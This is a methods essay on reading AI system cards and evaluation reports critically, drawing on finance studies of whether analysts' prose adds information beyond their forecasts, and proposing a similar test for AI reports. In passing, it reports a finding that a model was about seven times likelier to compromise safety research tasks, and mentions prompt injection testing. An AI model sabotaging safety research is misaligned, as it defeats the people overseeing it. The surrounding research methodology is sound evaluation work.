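An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability that the model could replace an entry-level researcher. If it could, the survey would still have a 50% chance of ending with no "yes" answers. If it couldn't, the chance would be 95%. After a survey with no "yes" answers, the probability that it could replace the researcher is

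(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 5.5%.

The survey has roughly halved the probability, but 5.5% is too high to call the possibility ruled out. Now suppose months of public use go by without a credible report of automated research. This would have a 10% chance of happening if the model had the ability, and would be certain if it did not. The probability becomes

(0.055 × 0.10) / (0.055 × 0.10 + 0.945 × 1) ≈ 0.6%.

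The conclusion is now well supported, mostly by evidence that was not in the report.

That later evidence can't justify Anthropic's decision in February, which came before the model had been in public use for months. But Anthropic also had evidence besides the survey. In the card, it says its staff found a significant number of real research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This is arguably better evidence than the survey, because a drop-in replacement should not fail many such tasks. METR found similar material from Anthropic useful, but still wanted outside evidence before calling the risk very low.

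### Recording what an outsider could verify

For each important result, the reader should record who produced it, who else could check it and what they would need. The results for Opus 4.6 vary a lot. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the visual puzzles, reported the model's score on them itself, using questions it keeps private. Anyone with access to the model could test it on the public software problems, but they would need Anthropic's experimental scaffold to reproduce the 427-fold speedup and its staff to repeat the survey.

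Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the two models' strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or its own evaluation methods, while others needed very large amounts of computing power or settings that the company did not offer to the public. When Simula published its findings, outsiders could not run the models at all, because Anthropic had shut both down worldwide in response to a US export-control order.

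Simula found similar practices across the industry, so readers can learn little from an unverifiable result about how one developer compares with another. Outside testing does not solve the problem, as results for OpenAI's GPT-5 show. Reuel and colleagues collected 213 published results for the model, of which OpenAI had reported only 27. Of the 213, 202 omitted how much randomness the model's output had, how long its answers could be, or both, and both settings are needed to repeat the test. On one mathematics benchmark, three organisations reported scores from 84.7% to 98.9%.

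An outside analysis needs checking too. Simula criticises Anthropic for reporting several safety regressions quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The clearest example is the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The card's executive summary doesn't mention this, so the criticism is fair. But the summary does mention another of Simula's examples, that responses to conversations about suicide and self-harm got worse.

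Simula also says the model became worse at resisting prompt injection, attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. In the summary, Anthropic reports the best result yet on an outside benchmark for the same kind of attack. Both claims could be right, since the card covers several such tests, so a reader should find the test behind each claim before repeating it. A reader should also check the starting rate behind the sevenfold increase, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would call for a very different response than a rise from 10% to 70%.

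### How the reading can go wrong

People remember vivid incidents, and journalists have good reasons to lead with them. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, published the week after Opus 4.6 was released, is a typical example. It quotes a passage about new tests in which both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were more susceptible to harmful misuse, so the passage gives no reason to think the newer model was worse. A reader who collects only such passages can make almost any long report look alarming.

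A good check is for two people to label every passage in the relevant chapters independently, using written definitions, and to report how far they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when most passages are unremarkable. Suppose each reader marks 10 of 100 passages as incidents, and they have six of these in common. They agree on 92 passages, the six incidents and 86 others. But two readers who each marked 10 passages at random would agree on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

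κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
= (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. At 0.56, the readers should find out where their definitions differ, rewrite them and test them on a new chapter. High agreement shows that the list of incidents isn't just one reader's taste, but it doesn't prove the labels are useful, since two people can share a bias.

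Readers can also mistake a more candid report for evidence of a more dangerous model. Simula judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about test answers leaking into training data. Counting admitted problems would penalise Anthropic for this and let developers improve their standing by admitting less. To compare two developers, readers can instead look up each problem that one reports in the other's report, and record whether the other developer found it, looked and did not find it, or never reported looking. Readers can compare the models only on problems that both developers looked for with reasonably similar tests.

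The opposite mistake is to assume that a missing result means the model is safe. Anthropic writes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation spent a week testing whether Opus 4.6 could help biology experts with accurate protocols and workable ideas in a national security context, but the section gives no result. Mowshowitz notes that accepting Anthropic's verdict means assuming the tests found nothing serious enough to change it.

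Readers can avoid this by writing down their questions before they open the report, then marking each one "result given", "tested but no result given", "not tested" or "not mentioned". Only a result should count as evidence about the model's performance. Readers would mark the biology exercise "tested but no result given". The government may keep such findings confidential whatever they are, so the missing result doesn't indicate whether the model did well or badly.

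## How finance researchers measured what analysts' text adds to their numbers

A careful reader can find the passages that qualify a headline score, but testing whether those passages help predict what happens later requires many reports that present their main results in the same form, and an outcome to compare them with. Stock analysts' reports meet both conditions. Commercial databases hold more than a million of them, most contain the same few forecasts, and share prices respond to them within days.

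### The reports and the outcome

"Sell-side" analysts work for banks and brokerages, and write about companies whose shares their employers' clients might buy. Their reports usually contain three summary numbers:

- a recommendation, on a five-step scale from "strong buy" to "strong sell"
- a forecast of the company's earnings per share
- a target price, which the analyst expects the shares to reach within about 12 months.

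The prose covers subjects such as sales, costs, competitors, managers and risks. Unlike a developer writing a system card, an analyst describes somebody else's product, but the analyst's employer often does business with the company that makes it. In *Information Content of Equity Analyst Reports*, Asquith, Mikhail and Au (2003) found that the employer had an underwriting relationship with the company, meaning that it helped the company sell new shares or bonds, in 52.6% of the reports they read. Analysts also depend on company managers for information. Only 0.5% of the reports advised selling, so "hold" probably covered a wide range of opinions that the prose could distinguish.

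Investors seem to value the text of analysts' reports. *Analysts' Belief Formation in Their Own Words* (Ke, 2024) cites a magazine survey in which written reports ranked fifth and earnings forecasts 12th among the things investors considered when voting for the best analysts.

Most studies measure investors' response by the abnormal return, the part of a share's gain or loss that the market's overall movement does not explain. If a share rises 3% over three days while the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is 2%. Asquith and colleagues added up abnormal returns over the five days centred on each report's release. They included several days because news of a recommendation often gets out before the full report. The date on the report differed from the date a data company had recorded for the recommendation in 41.4% of cases. When the two dates differed, the report's was nearly always later.

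Researchers usually work with changes in an analyst's numbers, because investors learn little from a $50 target price if the same analyst published it last month. A rise from $45 to $50 gives them new information.

### The core regression

The basic method is to fit two equations to the same set of reports:

abnormal return = a + b × numbers + error

abnormal return = a + b × numbers + c × text + error

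Here "numbers" stands for the changes in the recommendation, earnings forecast and target price, each with its own coefficient, and "text" is a measure of the prose. The coefficient c is the difference in return associated with a one-unit difference in the text measure among reports with the same numbers. If c is reliably different from zero, the text carries incremental information about the return. This test is narrower than the general definition of incremental information because the equation captures only straight-line effects on the average return. It could miss, for example, text that predicted larger swings in both directions.

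Researchers also compare how well the two equations fit, using R², the share of the variation in returns that an equation explains. One version is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared actual returns).

Suppose two reports preceded returns of +2% and −1%, and the equation predicted +1% and −1%. The squared errors add up to 1 and the squared returns to 5, so R² is 80%. If the equation had predicted −1% and +1%, the squared errors would add up to 13 and R² would be −160%. A negative R² means the predictions had a larger total squared error than guessing zero every time.

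The gain in R² from adding the text can overstate what the text contributes. When researchers calculate ordinary R² on the same reports they used to fit the equation, adding a variable never lowers it, even if the variable is random noise. Asquith and colleagues used adjusted R², which includes a penalty for each extra variable. A stricter approach is to fit the equation on earlier reports and calculate R² on later ones. This out-of-sample R² usually falls if the added variable is useless.

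### Turning prose into a variable

Researchers must convert text into numbers before they can use it in a regression, and their choice of method limits what they can find. Asquith and colleagues, with their assistants, read all 1,126 reports by hand. The reports were written by 56 leading analysts between 1997 and 1999. The readers looked for remarks in 14 categories, including revenue growth, new products, management and competition. They scored each positive remark +1 and each negative remark −1, however forceful it was, because readers might disagree about whether a "very large" improvement was stronger than a "large" one.

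The researchers called the total the "strength of arguments". It is the number of favourable points minus the number of unfavourable ones, so it is closer to a measure of tone than of the quality of the reasoning. A detailed case for higher revenue scores the same as a passing mention. The average was 2.8 for reports that upgraded a company and −0.2 for those that downgraded it, so even downgrades made almost as many favourable points as unfavourable ones on average.

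Few research teams could read hundreds of thousands of reports this way, so for *Evidence on the Information Content of Text in Analyst Reports*, Huang, Zang and Zheng (2014) trained a program to label the sentences in 363,952 reports. People first labelled 10,000 sentences as positive, negative or neutral, and the program learned which words made each label more likely. It then labelled the remaining sentences, and the researchers calculated each report's tone from the labels.

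The program was more accurate than the word lists that earlier researchers had used to count favourable and unfavourable terms. A general-purpose list can count "liability" as unfavourable when an analyst is only describing a balance sheet, whereas the program was trained on analysts' sentences. But the program still reduced each report to a single measure of tone.

Lv (2024), in *The Value of Information from Sell-side Analysts*, tried to keep more of each report's meaning by using Meta's language model LLaMA-2 to convert the report into an embedding, a list of 5,120 numbers. Texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Unlike a tone measure, an embedding can distinguish a sentence that only states that earnings missed forecasts from one that explains that a drug's sales fell short because of distribution problems.

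With 5,120 variables, an ordinary regression would find many coincidental patterns. Lv therefore used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, and judged the results on data not used to fit the model. The data covered 122,252 reports on companies in the S&P 100, a group of very large American firms, and the test period ran from 2015 to 2023. Lv left out reports from earnings announcement days and removed standard disclosures from the rest.

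### How much the text added

All three studies found that the text added information beyond the numbers. In the main regression by Asquith and colleagues, adding the strength of the arguments and a variable for business ties to the three numbers raised adjusted R² from 21.9% to 25.3%. The business-ties variable had no significant effect. Each additional net positive argument was associated with a five-day return about one percentage point higher.

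Without the analysts' arguments, the equation predicted a return of 2.7% for an upgrade with no change in the forecasts. When the arguments were added, the predicted return for an upgrade with no net arguments in its favour fell to 0.1%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Part of the effect that earlier researchers had attributed to the upgrade itself may therefore have come from the reasons analysts gave for it.

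Every analyst in this small sample had won first place in a magazine's annual ranking, and earlier research had found that such analysts' recommendations move prices more than ordinary analysts' do. The main regression used only the 390 of the 1,126 reports that had a target price and an earnings forecast from a previous report within 60 days.

Asquith and colleagues also tested whether arguments mattered more for upgrades, downgrades or unchanged recommendations. For this they used only the 193 reports that did not coincide with other company news, and estimated 15 coefficients from them. Arguments mattered most for downgrades. For upgrades, more favourable arguments went with slightly lower returns, which makes little sense and may well be due to the small sample. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions about each type of recommendation, but the main finding does not depend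 on it.

The much larger study by Huang and colleagues makes it unlikely that the main finding was a fluke. After controlling for the analysts' numbers, they found that two-day returns were 0.41 percentage points higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in how favourable the text was. Lv applied the same kind of tone measure to the S&P 100 reports and found a corresponding figure of 0.54 percentage points over three days, but this is a looser check because that regression did not include the analysts' numbers.

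Investors also gave more weight to bad news. Huang and colleagues found that negative text had more than twice the effect of positive text. In the smaller study, a negative argument went with a fall of about 2.1 percentage points and a positive one with a rise of 0.7. This fits analysts' incentives. If criticism could lose an analyst access to managers or lose the bank a client, investors have good reason to take it seriously.

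Lv's results allow the most direct comparison between text and numbers:

| What the equation used | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|
| Changes in the three numbers | 9.01% |
| Text | 10.19% |
| Both | 12.28% |

Lv concludes that the text carries more economically significant information than the forecasts. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that each contains information the other lacks. The gap between 9.01% and 10.19% has a t-statistic of 1.66, below the usual cut-off of about 2. The gains from combining the two have t-statistics of 3.95 and 3.77.

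To check whether the text did well only because analysts repeat their forecasts in it, Lv removed every number from the reports and ran the test again. R² was 10.95%, this time significantly above the result for the forecasts. This does not fully rule out repetition, since a sentence such as "we are raising our target price" shows the direction of a change without containing a number.

An R² of 12.28% leaves almost 88% of the variation unexplained, because share prices move for many reasons in three days. Even a small advantage can be worth a lot of money. Lv estimates that investors who had the information in the text and the numbers two days early could make an average of $0.47 million per stock over a three-day window. The text alone would be worth $0.38 million and the numbers alone $0.34 million.

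In the older study, Asquith and colleagues measured fit on the same reports they used to estimate the regression, and they chose different companies, years and return windows. Their R² of about 25% therefore does not mean that their method was twice as good.

### Dividing the credit

Lv's three figures are enough to work out how much of the explained variation comes from each source:

- Text adds 12.28 − 9.01 = 3.27 percentage points to the numbers.
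- Numbers add 12.28 − 10.19 = 2.09 points to the text.
- The remaining 12.28 − 3.27 − 2.09 = 6.92 points are shared.

The shared part, which either source could explain alone, is more than half of the total. This overlap is unsurprising, because an analyst who cuts a forecast normally explains why. For a reader who already has the numbers, the text adds 3.27 points, not 10.19.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors, gives a different answer. It averages what each source adds over every order in which a researcher could include them. With two sources there are only two orders. Text adds 10.19 points if it comes first and 3.27 if it comes second, while the numbers add 9.01 or 2.09:

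text: (10.19 + 3.27) / 2 = 6.73

numbers: (9.01 + 2.09) / 2 = 5.55

The two values add up to 12.28, and the text's share is about 55%. The method divides the shared 6.92 points equally between the two sources, which is reasonable if nobody knows which one investors relied on. But the text's share then overstates what someone would gain by reading the prose after seeing the forecasts.

Lv used the Shapley value to divide the text's contribution among 17 topics, averaging what each topic added across all possible combinations of the others. Analysis of the income statement, which covers a company's revenue, expenses and profit, accounted for 67% of the contribution. Within that topic, sentences that interpreted the results contributed nearly three times as much as those that only reported figures. To separate the topics, Lv had to process each sentence on its own, which lowered R² by 2.25 points,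 evidently because some of the information lay in how sentences fitted together.

### Where the text added little

Tone alone predicted returns poorly in Lv's tests. The measure modelled on Huang and colleagues' method explained 0.05% of the variation in returns out of sample, and one that used BERT, a newer language model, explained 3.78%. The first figure is consistent with the 41 basis points because, with hundreds of thousands of reports, researchers can reliably detect a small average effect even if it explains almost none of the variation between individual reports.

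Adding the BERT tone measure to the analysts' numbers raised R² from 9.01% to 10.58%, a gain of 1.57 percentage points. Adding the full text instead raised it by 3.27 points, so slightly more than half of the text's contribution came from content that tone did not capture. Tone added nothing once the equation included the full text.

These results also depend on the model that converts the text into numbers. With embeddings from BERT or a small OpenAI model, the text alone explained less than 6%. A researcher who had tried only those models would have concluded that the prose was much less informative than the forecasts. A small gain from adding text can therefore mean that the model failed to capture the information in it.

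The text also performed poorly for reports that repeated an earlier earnings forecast. Its out-of-sample R² was −2.71%, and the R² for text and numbers together was −0.66%, not significantly different from zero. When analysts changed the earnings forecast, the text explained 14.27%. Lv's other comparisons show that text can have explanatory power even when the recommendation or target price is unchanged. Where analysts repeated their recommendation, the text explained 9.85%. However, analysts changed recommendations in only 2.3% of reports, so many of the reports with an unchanged recommendation contained a new earnings forecast or target price. Where the target price was unchanged, the text explained 2.57%, a small but statistically significant amount.

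### What a price reaction can show

An abnormal return shows that investors responded, but not that the text was right. An analyst's false but persuasive claim that moves a share price by 2% counts as information in the regression, just as a true one would.

Investors can respond strongly to predictions that often fail. In Asquith and colleagues' regressions, they responded more to changes in target prices than to equal percentage changes in earnings forecasts. Yet only 54% of the targets were reached, even though a share price had to touch its target only once in the next 12 months to count as a success. Where analysts predicted a rise of 70% or more, fewer than a quarter of the targets were reached. An over-optimistic target can still contain news if the analyst has just changed it, so investors were not necessarily wrong to respond. But researchers can't use that response to measure how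 accurate the targets were.

The price may also have influenced the text. Lv's three-day window begins the day before a report's release, so an analyst could see a share fall on Monday and publish a gloomy explanation on Tuesday. The regression would then count Monday's fall as part of the return explained by the text. Lv controlled for returns from ten days to two days before the report, but that period ends before Monday. Starting the window on the day of release is a better check. Lv tried this and several other windows, and the text's R² was between 6.9% and 7.6% in all of them. The text therefore still explained a substantial part of the variation in returns, though less than in the main test. Even when the window starts on the day of release, an analyst could be responding to a price change earlier that day.

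### Text that repeats other news

Investors may be responding to news that the analyst has only repeated. About 53% of the reports in the older study came out within four days of another announcement about the company, such as earnings, a merger or a lawsuit. When Asquith and colleagues excluded these reports, the gain in adjusted R² from adding the arguments and business ties shrank from 3.4 points to 1.1. The effect of each argument was also smaller, though still significant.

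For reports that coincided with other news, only the arguments and target prices were significant variables. Asquith and colleagues took this as evidence that analysts help investors interpret announcements. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if analysts summarised an announcement and investors responded to the announcement itself.

Lv tested this possibility more directly, using reports released one day after a company announced its earnings. Managers normally discuss these results with analysts in a conference call, and Lv compared the reports with the call transcripts. Transcripts alone explained 4.20% of the variation in returns, reports alone explained 9.72%, and the two together explained 11.96%. The reports added 7.76 percentage points to what the transcripts explained, and the two overlapped by only 1.96 points.

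This is good evidence that analysts do more than repeat what managers said, but the comparison favoured the reports. The language model could process only 8,192 tokens, or word fragments, and the median transcript had 13,029. Lv cut off the rest, which removed at least the last third of a typical call, while most reports fitted in full. The test also did not cover news stories or other analysts' reports, which could contain the same information.

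The timing of the effect also leaves some doubt. In the first week after an earnings announcement, the text explained 9.80% of the variation. In each of the following 12 weeks it explained less than 3%, and predictions based on it were often worse than guessing zero. Analysts may be most useful when there are fresh results to interpret, but this is also when their text is most likely to overlap with other information that moves the price.

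### Tests on later outcomes

A stronger design keeps the numbers and the text on the right-hand side of the equation but replaces the immediate return with something that happens later, such as the company's earnings:

later earnings = a + b × numbers + c × text + error

Future earnings depend much less than share prices do on whether investors found a report persuasive. The analyst also can't have copied those earnings from the news, because they don't exist yet. If the text predicts earnings after the equation accounts for the analyst's own forecast, it contained useful information that the forecast left out.

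Huang and colleagues ran a test of this kind and found that the text helped predict earnings growth over the following five years. Ke found a similar result with more than 1.1 million reports, whose text helped predict companies' later earnings even after accounting for the analysts' numerical forecasts and observable characteristics of the stocks.

Ke also used the text to predict the analysts' forecast errors. Suppose analysts forecast earnings of $2.00 per share in 1,000 reports that also describe a growing backlog of orders, and the companies earn $2.10 on average. A reader could have improved the forecasts by adding ten cents whenever the text mentioned a growing backlog. Such corrections would not work if the forecasts already reflected all the information in the text. Ke found that corrections based on the text did work, including on reports not used to fit the model.

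This does not mean that readers should take the text at face value. Ke found that in short-term forecasts, analysts responded too little to most kinds of information. In long-term forecasts, they responded too much to information about business operations, management and the wider economy, which they tended to describe in words rather than figures. If a glowing account of new management leads an analyst to raise a long-term forecast too far, the account is a sign that results will fall short of that forecast. It still carries incremental information, but a reader who believed it would make the same mistake as the analyst.

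Later share prices can also show that the market's first reaction to a report was wrong. Lv (2025), in *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?*, used the text of 1.2 million reports to predict returns over the next 12 months. Buying the shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against those with the lowest gained an average of 1.04% a month, or 0.68% after allowing for well-known patterns in returns. Most of the gain came from reports with a negative tone, often downgrades, in which the analyst still described good long-term prospects.

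Lv's explanation is that investors overreacted to the bad news and prices later recovered. In that case, a test on three-day returns would show that the gloomy passages moved the price, but could miss the long-term assessment that proved more useful. The topics that mattered in Lv's two studies fit this account. Income statement analysis dominated the immediate response, whereas passages on strategy, valuation and growth contributed 41% of the 12-month portfolio's risk-adjusted return despite making up only 15% of the text. All financial analysis together contributed about 16%. The studies used different companies and measures, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but which parts of a report appear informative may depend on the outcome researchers choose.

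Returns over 12 months still depend on prices, and some of the portfolio's gain could be compensation for a risk that Lv's controls missed. Earnings avoid that problem, but managers have some discretion in reporting them, and companies that fail or merge may drop out of a five-year study. Many other events also affect a company over five years, which makes any effect of the text harder to detect.

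A language model's training data can also bias tests on past reports. Training text from 2022 may describe what happened to a company after an analyst's 2015 report, so the model's embedding of that report could contain hints about the outcome. Lv checked for this by testing four models only on periods after their training data ended. The portfolios earned between 1.76% and 5.28% a month, more than in the main test, so this bias is unlikely to explain the result.

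## How to run the same test on AI evaluation reports

No published study appears to have tested whether the text of AI evaluation reports predicts later outcomes for models with the same scores, but researchers have done parts of the work. *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, started from about 460,000 model cards on Hugging Face and compared the risks developers mention with the harms in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports. Malicious use made up 4% of the risks mentioned but more than 22% of the recorded harms. Bias and toxicity made up 44% of the risks mentioned and 27% of the harms. The comparison leaves out the models' scores, and its figures are totals for whole categories, so they can't show whether criminals are more likely to misuse a model whose card warns of fraud.

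*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compares evaluation scores with later outcomes but does not examine the text of the reports. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. After release, they measured how often the new model misbehaved in actual use. For types of disallowed content whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. A standard test in OpenAI's system cards, which uses prompts that had caused misbehaviour before, was right 54% of the time, little better than chance. The text of the cards might contain predictive information that the scores lack, but nobody has checked whether it does.

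A full test needs scores, text and later outcomes for the same models.

### Matching the documents

An outside evaluator's report resembles an analyst's report because it describes somebody else's product. A system card is more like a company's press release about its own results. The findings on analysts are therefore a better guide to what text from METR or Apollo Research might add than to what a developer's might, so researchers should test the two kinds of document separately. For an outside evaluator's report, researchers could ask whether it adds anything to the developer's card, just as Lv asked whether analysts' reports added anything to managers' conference calls. A developer's summary of an evaluator's findings should be grouped with the card, since the developer chose what to include.

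The match is imperfect because an analyst's earnings forecast predicts the same quantity that researchers later look up, whereas a refusal rate does not predict any particular number of incidents. Researchers have to estimate how the score relates to the outcome, and a badly chosen score will make the text look more informative than it is. If the score measures knowledge of biology and the outcome is a data leak, almost any sentence about data leaks will seem to add information. A fair test uses the best available score for the behaviour in question.

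Developers, unlike analysts, can also fix the problems they describe. If a developer finds a way around its safeguards, describes it in the card and closes it before release, the description may be associated with fewer incidents even though the weakness was real. Anyone coding the text should record whether the developer says it has fixed the problem.

### Choosing an outcome

AI models have no share price that responds to a report within days, so researchers must choose another outcome, and every candidate has a bias.

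Confirmed incidents matter most to readers, but whether an incident becomes public depends on who is looking for it. The AI Incident Database held 869 incidents based on 4,406 media reports when Rao and colleagues used it, so it overrepresents events that journalists cover. Developers that are closely watched, or that investigate their own models and publish the results, will have more confirmed incidents than equally dangerous competitors.

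Suppose two developers each release 100 models, and 30 of each developer's models cause a serious problem. Developer A is closely watched, so all 30 of its problems become public, while only 10 of developer B's do. A describes specific failures in 80 of its cards and B in 20, but whether a card does so is unrelated to whether its model causes a problem. On average, 26 of the 100 cards that describe specific failures will be followed by a confirmed incident (24 from A and 2 from B), compared with 14 of the 100 that don't (6 from A and 8 from B). Specific descriptions will appear to predict serious problems, but only because A writes more of them and more of A's problems become public.

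Independent retests avoid some of this bias, because researchers can run them on every model in the sample. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) retested claims from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The researchers found 56 safety claims in three areas, including self-harm and violence. Outsiders could test 29 of these by prompting the models, and an existing set of harmful requests covered 17 of the 29. For nine of the 17, refusal was the right behaviour to test for. The researchers reworded the requests and found counterexamples to six of the nine.

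Their work also shows how easily a retest can go wrong. Automatic graders flagged 312 cases as ones where a model refused the original request but complied with a reworded one. Human reviewers confirmed only 19, because in the rest the rewording had changed the request's intent or the model had not actually complied. Deciding what contradicts a claim also takes judgement. In the card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic wrote of one social bias test that the model "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues counted a list of ethnic slurs, given in reply to an unrelated prompt, as a counterexample. Anthropic could fairly answer that the sentence was about the test. Retesters should write down what would contradict each claim before they run any tests.

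Retests also cover only what outsiders can access. Almost half of the 56 claims could not be tested by prompting, often because they concerned internal systems, and Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results. If the most alarming passages in a card are about internal use, a study based on retests will miss their value.

Restrictions after release, such as a withdrawal or new limits on who can use a model, are easy to date and hard to hide. But they can result from law, politics or commercial interests as well as from danger. They may also be a response to the text. If an official restricts a model because of a worrying passage, the passage will predict the restriction whether or not the worry was justified. Studies of share prices have the same weakness.

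The last option is to ask experts, a year or so later, how dangerous the model turned out to be. Experts can consider near misses and problems that never reached the news, but what they know about later events will influence their ratings. In the medical experiment *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors scored trainee doctors' decisions in written cases that differed only in the final sentence, which gave either a good or a bad result for the patient. The average score out of ten was 6.26 after a good result and 5.25 after a bad one. Experts who rate AI models will probably also have read the system cards, so their ratings may simply reflect the text of those cards.

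Rates of misbehaviour in actual use would be a better measure than any of these for common problems. Williams and colleagues measured them in about 1.3 million conversations, which let them see behaviour that nobody had complained about. But only the developer has such data, and OpenAI's own model graded the conversations, which excluded those from business customers and coding tools. Until developers share more, independent retests of every model in the sample are probably the best main outcome, with confirmed incidents as a check.

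### Reports, behaviours or claims

Researchers could treat each report, each behaviour or each claim as one observation. Whole reports are the simplest unit, but there are few of them, and one system card can contain good news about hacking and bad news about deception. Single claims are the most precise unit, and Moshood and colleagues got 56 from two cards, but many claims have no score of their own.

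Behaviours are a good compromise because a researcher can often find a score, a passage of text and a later measurement for something like "the model lies about which tools it used". Williams and colleagues took this approach with 20 kinds of misbehaviour across three releases, which gave them 60 pairs of predicted and actual rates.

Sixty pairs from three releases contain less information than 60 pairs from 60 releases, because whatever is unusual about one release affects all 20 of its behaviours. A common rough correction is

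effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of observations, m is the number in each group and ρ is how strongly members of the same group resemble each other, from 0 to 1. If ρ were 0.2, the 60 pairs would be worth 60 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 12.5 independent ones. Splitting reports into smaller pieces therefore adds much less evidence than it seems to.

One way to account for the grouping is to shuffle whole documents in the significance test. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) studied how often AI developers change commitments in their published safety rules without saying so, and tested whether itemised lists of changes were more complete than prose announcements. The hundreds of changes came from only eight pairs of documents, three with prose announcements and five with lists. Zhu compared the real difference with the differences under all 56 ways of assigning those labels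 to the eight pairs. The difference was not significant, but the smallest p-value this test can give is 1/56, or about 1.8%, so eight pairs can barely produce a significant result.

### Coding the text and choosing controls

Zhu's method is also a good template for turning the text of safety documents into data. The coding rules defined every category, and Zhu froze the rules before the final checks. An AI system then coded 710 commitments, quoting the passage behind each decision, and three fresh runs repeated the work. On a measure similar to Cohen's kappa, agreement between the runs was 0.92 to 0.94 on whether a change was material, and 0.76 to 0.80 on the harder question of whether the developer had announced the change fully, partly or not at all.

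Agreement between runs of the same model can show that the coding is consistent but not that it is correct, and only Zhu checked it by hand. A study of evaluation reports should have at least two people code a sample independently. The coders should not know what happened to the models afterwards, or they may find warnings they would otherwise have passed over.

The codes for evaluation reports should cover whether the text describes a specific failure, whether an outsider could reproduce it, whether the developer says it is fixed, and how much doubt the author expresses about the score. Tone needs its own code because it probably overlaps with detail. In the experiment with medical supervisors, 88% of the points in negative feedback were specific, compared with 44% in positive feedback. If evaluators write the same way, measuring only tone could make the effect of specific facts look like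 an effect of negative wording.

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Mamirov and colleagues spent less than $3 to have three language models judge, by majority vote, how complete the documentation of 50 AI models was under 23 headings.

The most important control is the headline score for the same behaviour. Researchers should also control for how many people use the model, since a popular model has more chances to cause an incident, and for the release date, because tests and reporting habits change quickly. They should control for the previous model's record too, because text that only repeats what people already knew about that model should not count as new information. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation for GPT-5.4 with the simple guess that each rate would stay the same, and the simulation did better in only 11 of 20 categories.

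### Comparing within a developer

The test also has to control for the developer, as a study of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) shows. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face for safety-related terms. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of these terms, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. When the researchers converted whole cards into embeddings, the cards of several big developers formed distinct clusters. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its card discussed safety.

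So a card's wording depends heavily on who wrote it, partly because of copying. Rao and colleagues found that 96% of the risk sections in their collection were exact duplicates of others. If developers also differ in how many of their incidents become public, a comparison across all cards will mix up these two differences, as in the example of developers A and B.

The remedy is to give each developer its own starting level in the regression:

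outcome = a(developer) + b × scores + c × text + error

The term a(developer) accounts for everything constant about a developer, including its house style and how closely outsiders watch it, so the coefficient c depends only on differences among reports from the same developer. In the invented example, 30% of A's models and 10% of B's have a confirmed incident whether or not the card describes a specific failure, so the false effect disappears.

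This comparison does not account for changes over time. If a developer becomes famous, starts writing longer cards and attracts more investigators in the same year, the text will again seem to predict incidents. If developers with franker cards really do make safer models, the comparison also discards that information, but we can't separate that effect from differences in disclosure with these data.

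A study should keep disclosure out of the outcome as well. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) combines several measures into one comparison of open and closed models, and finds that much of the difference between them is in transparency. With a sample of only ten, it would be hard to separate transparency from safety statistically.

### How many reports the test needs

The required sample depends on how much the text adds. Newsom (2024), in *Sample Size and Power for Regression*, gives the standard calculation, which for added text becomes

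f² = (R² with text − R² without text) / (1 − R² with text)

n = L / f² + k + 1.

Here f² is the ratio of what the text newly explains to what remains unexplained, and k is the number of variables in the equation. L depends on the risks of error the researchers accept. A common choice is a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none, and 80% power, an 80% chance of finding the effect if it is real. For one added variable, L is then (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85.

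In Lv's data, adding the text raised R² from 9.01% to 12.28%. If text added as much in AI reports, then

f² = (0.1228 − 0.0901) / (1 − 0.1228) ≈ 0.037.

With one variable for the scores and one for the text, n comes to about 214. Most of that comes from L / f², which is about 210, so the test needs roughly 210 independent reports. Smaller gains need far more:

| Assumed gain from the text | R² without and with text | Reports needed |
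|---|---|---|
| As large as for the full text in Lv's data | 9.01% and 12.28% | about 210 |
| As large as for tone alone in Lv's data | 9.01% and 10.58% | about 450 |
| One percentage point | 9.01% and 10.01% | about 710 |

Even the first row understates how many reports the full method needs. Its 210 reports are enough only to test one simple text measure that the researchers fixed in advance, such as whether the card describes a reproducible failure. They are too few to also discover which of thousands of textual features to use. Lv's program learned which text mattered from an initial sample of about 73,000 reports.

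A yes-or-no outcome requires even more cases when one answer is rare. In published tables that Newsom cites, detecting a 50% increase in the odds of an outcome takes 225 cases if the outcome happens half the time, and 628 if it happens a tenth of the time. If 5% of models had a confirmed incident, only ten or eleven of 210 reports would cover a model that had one.

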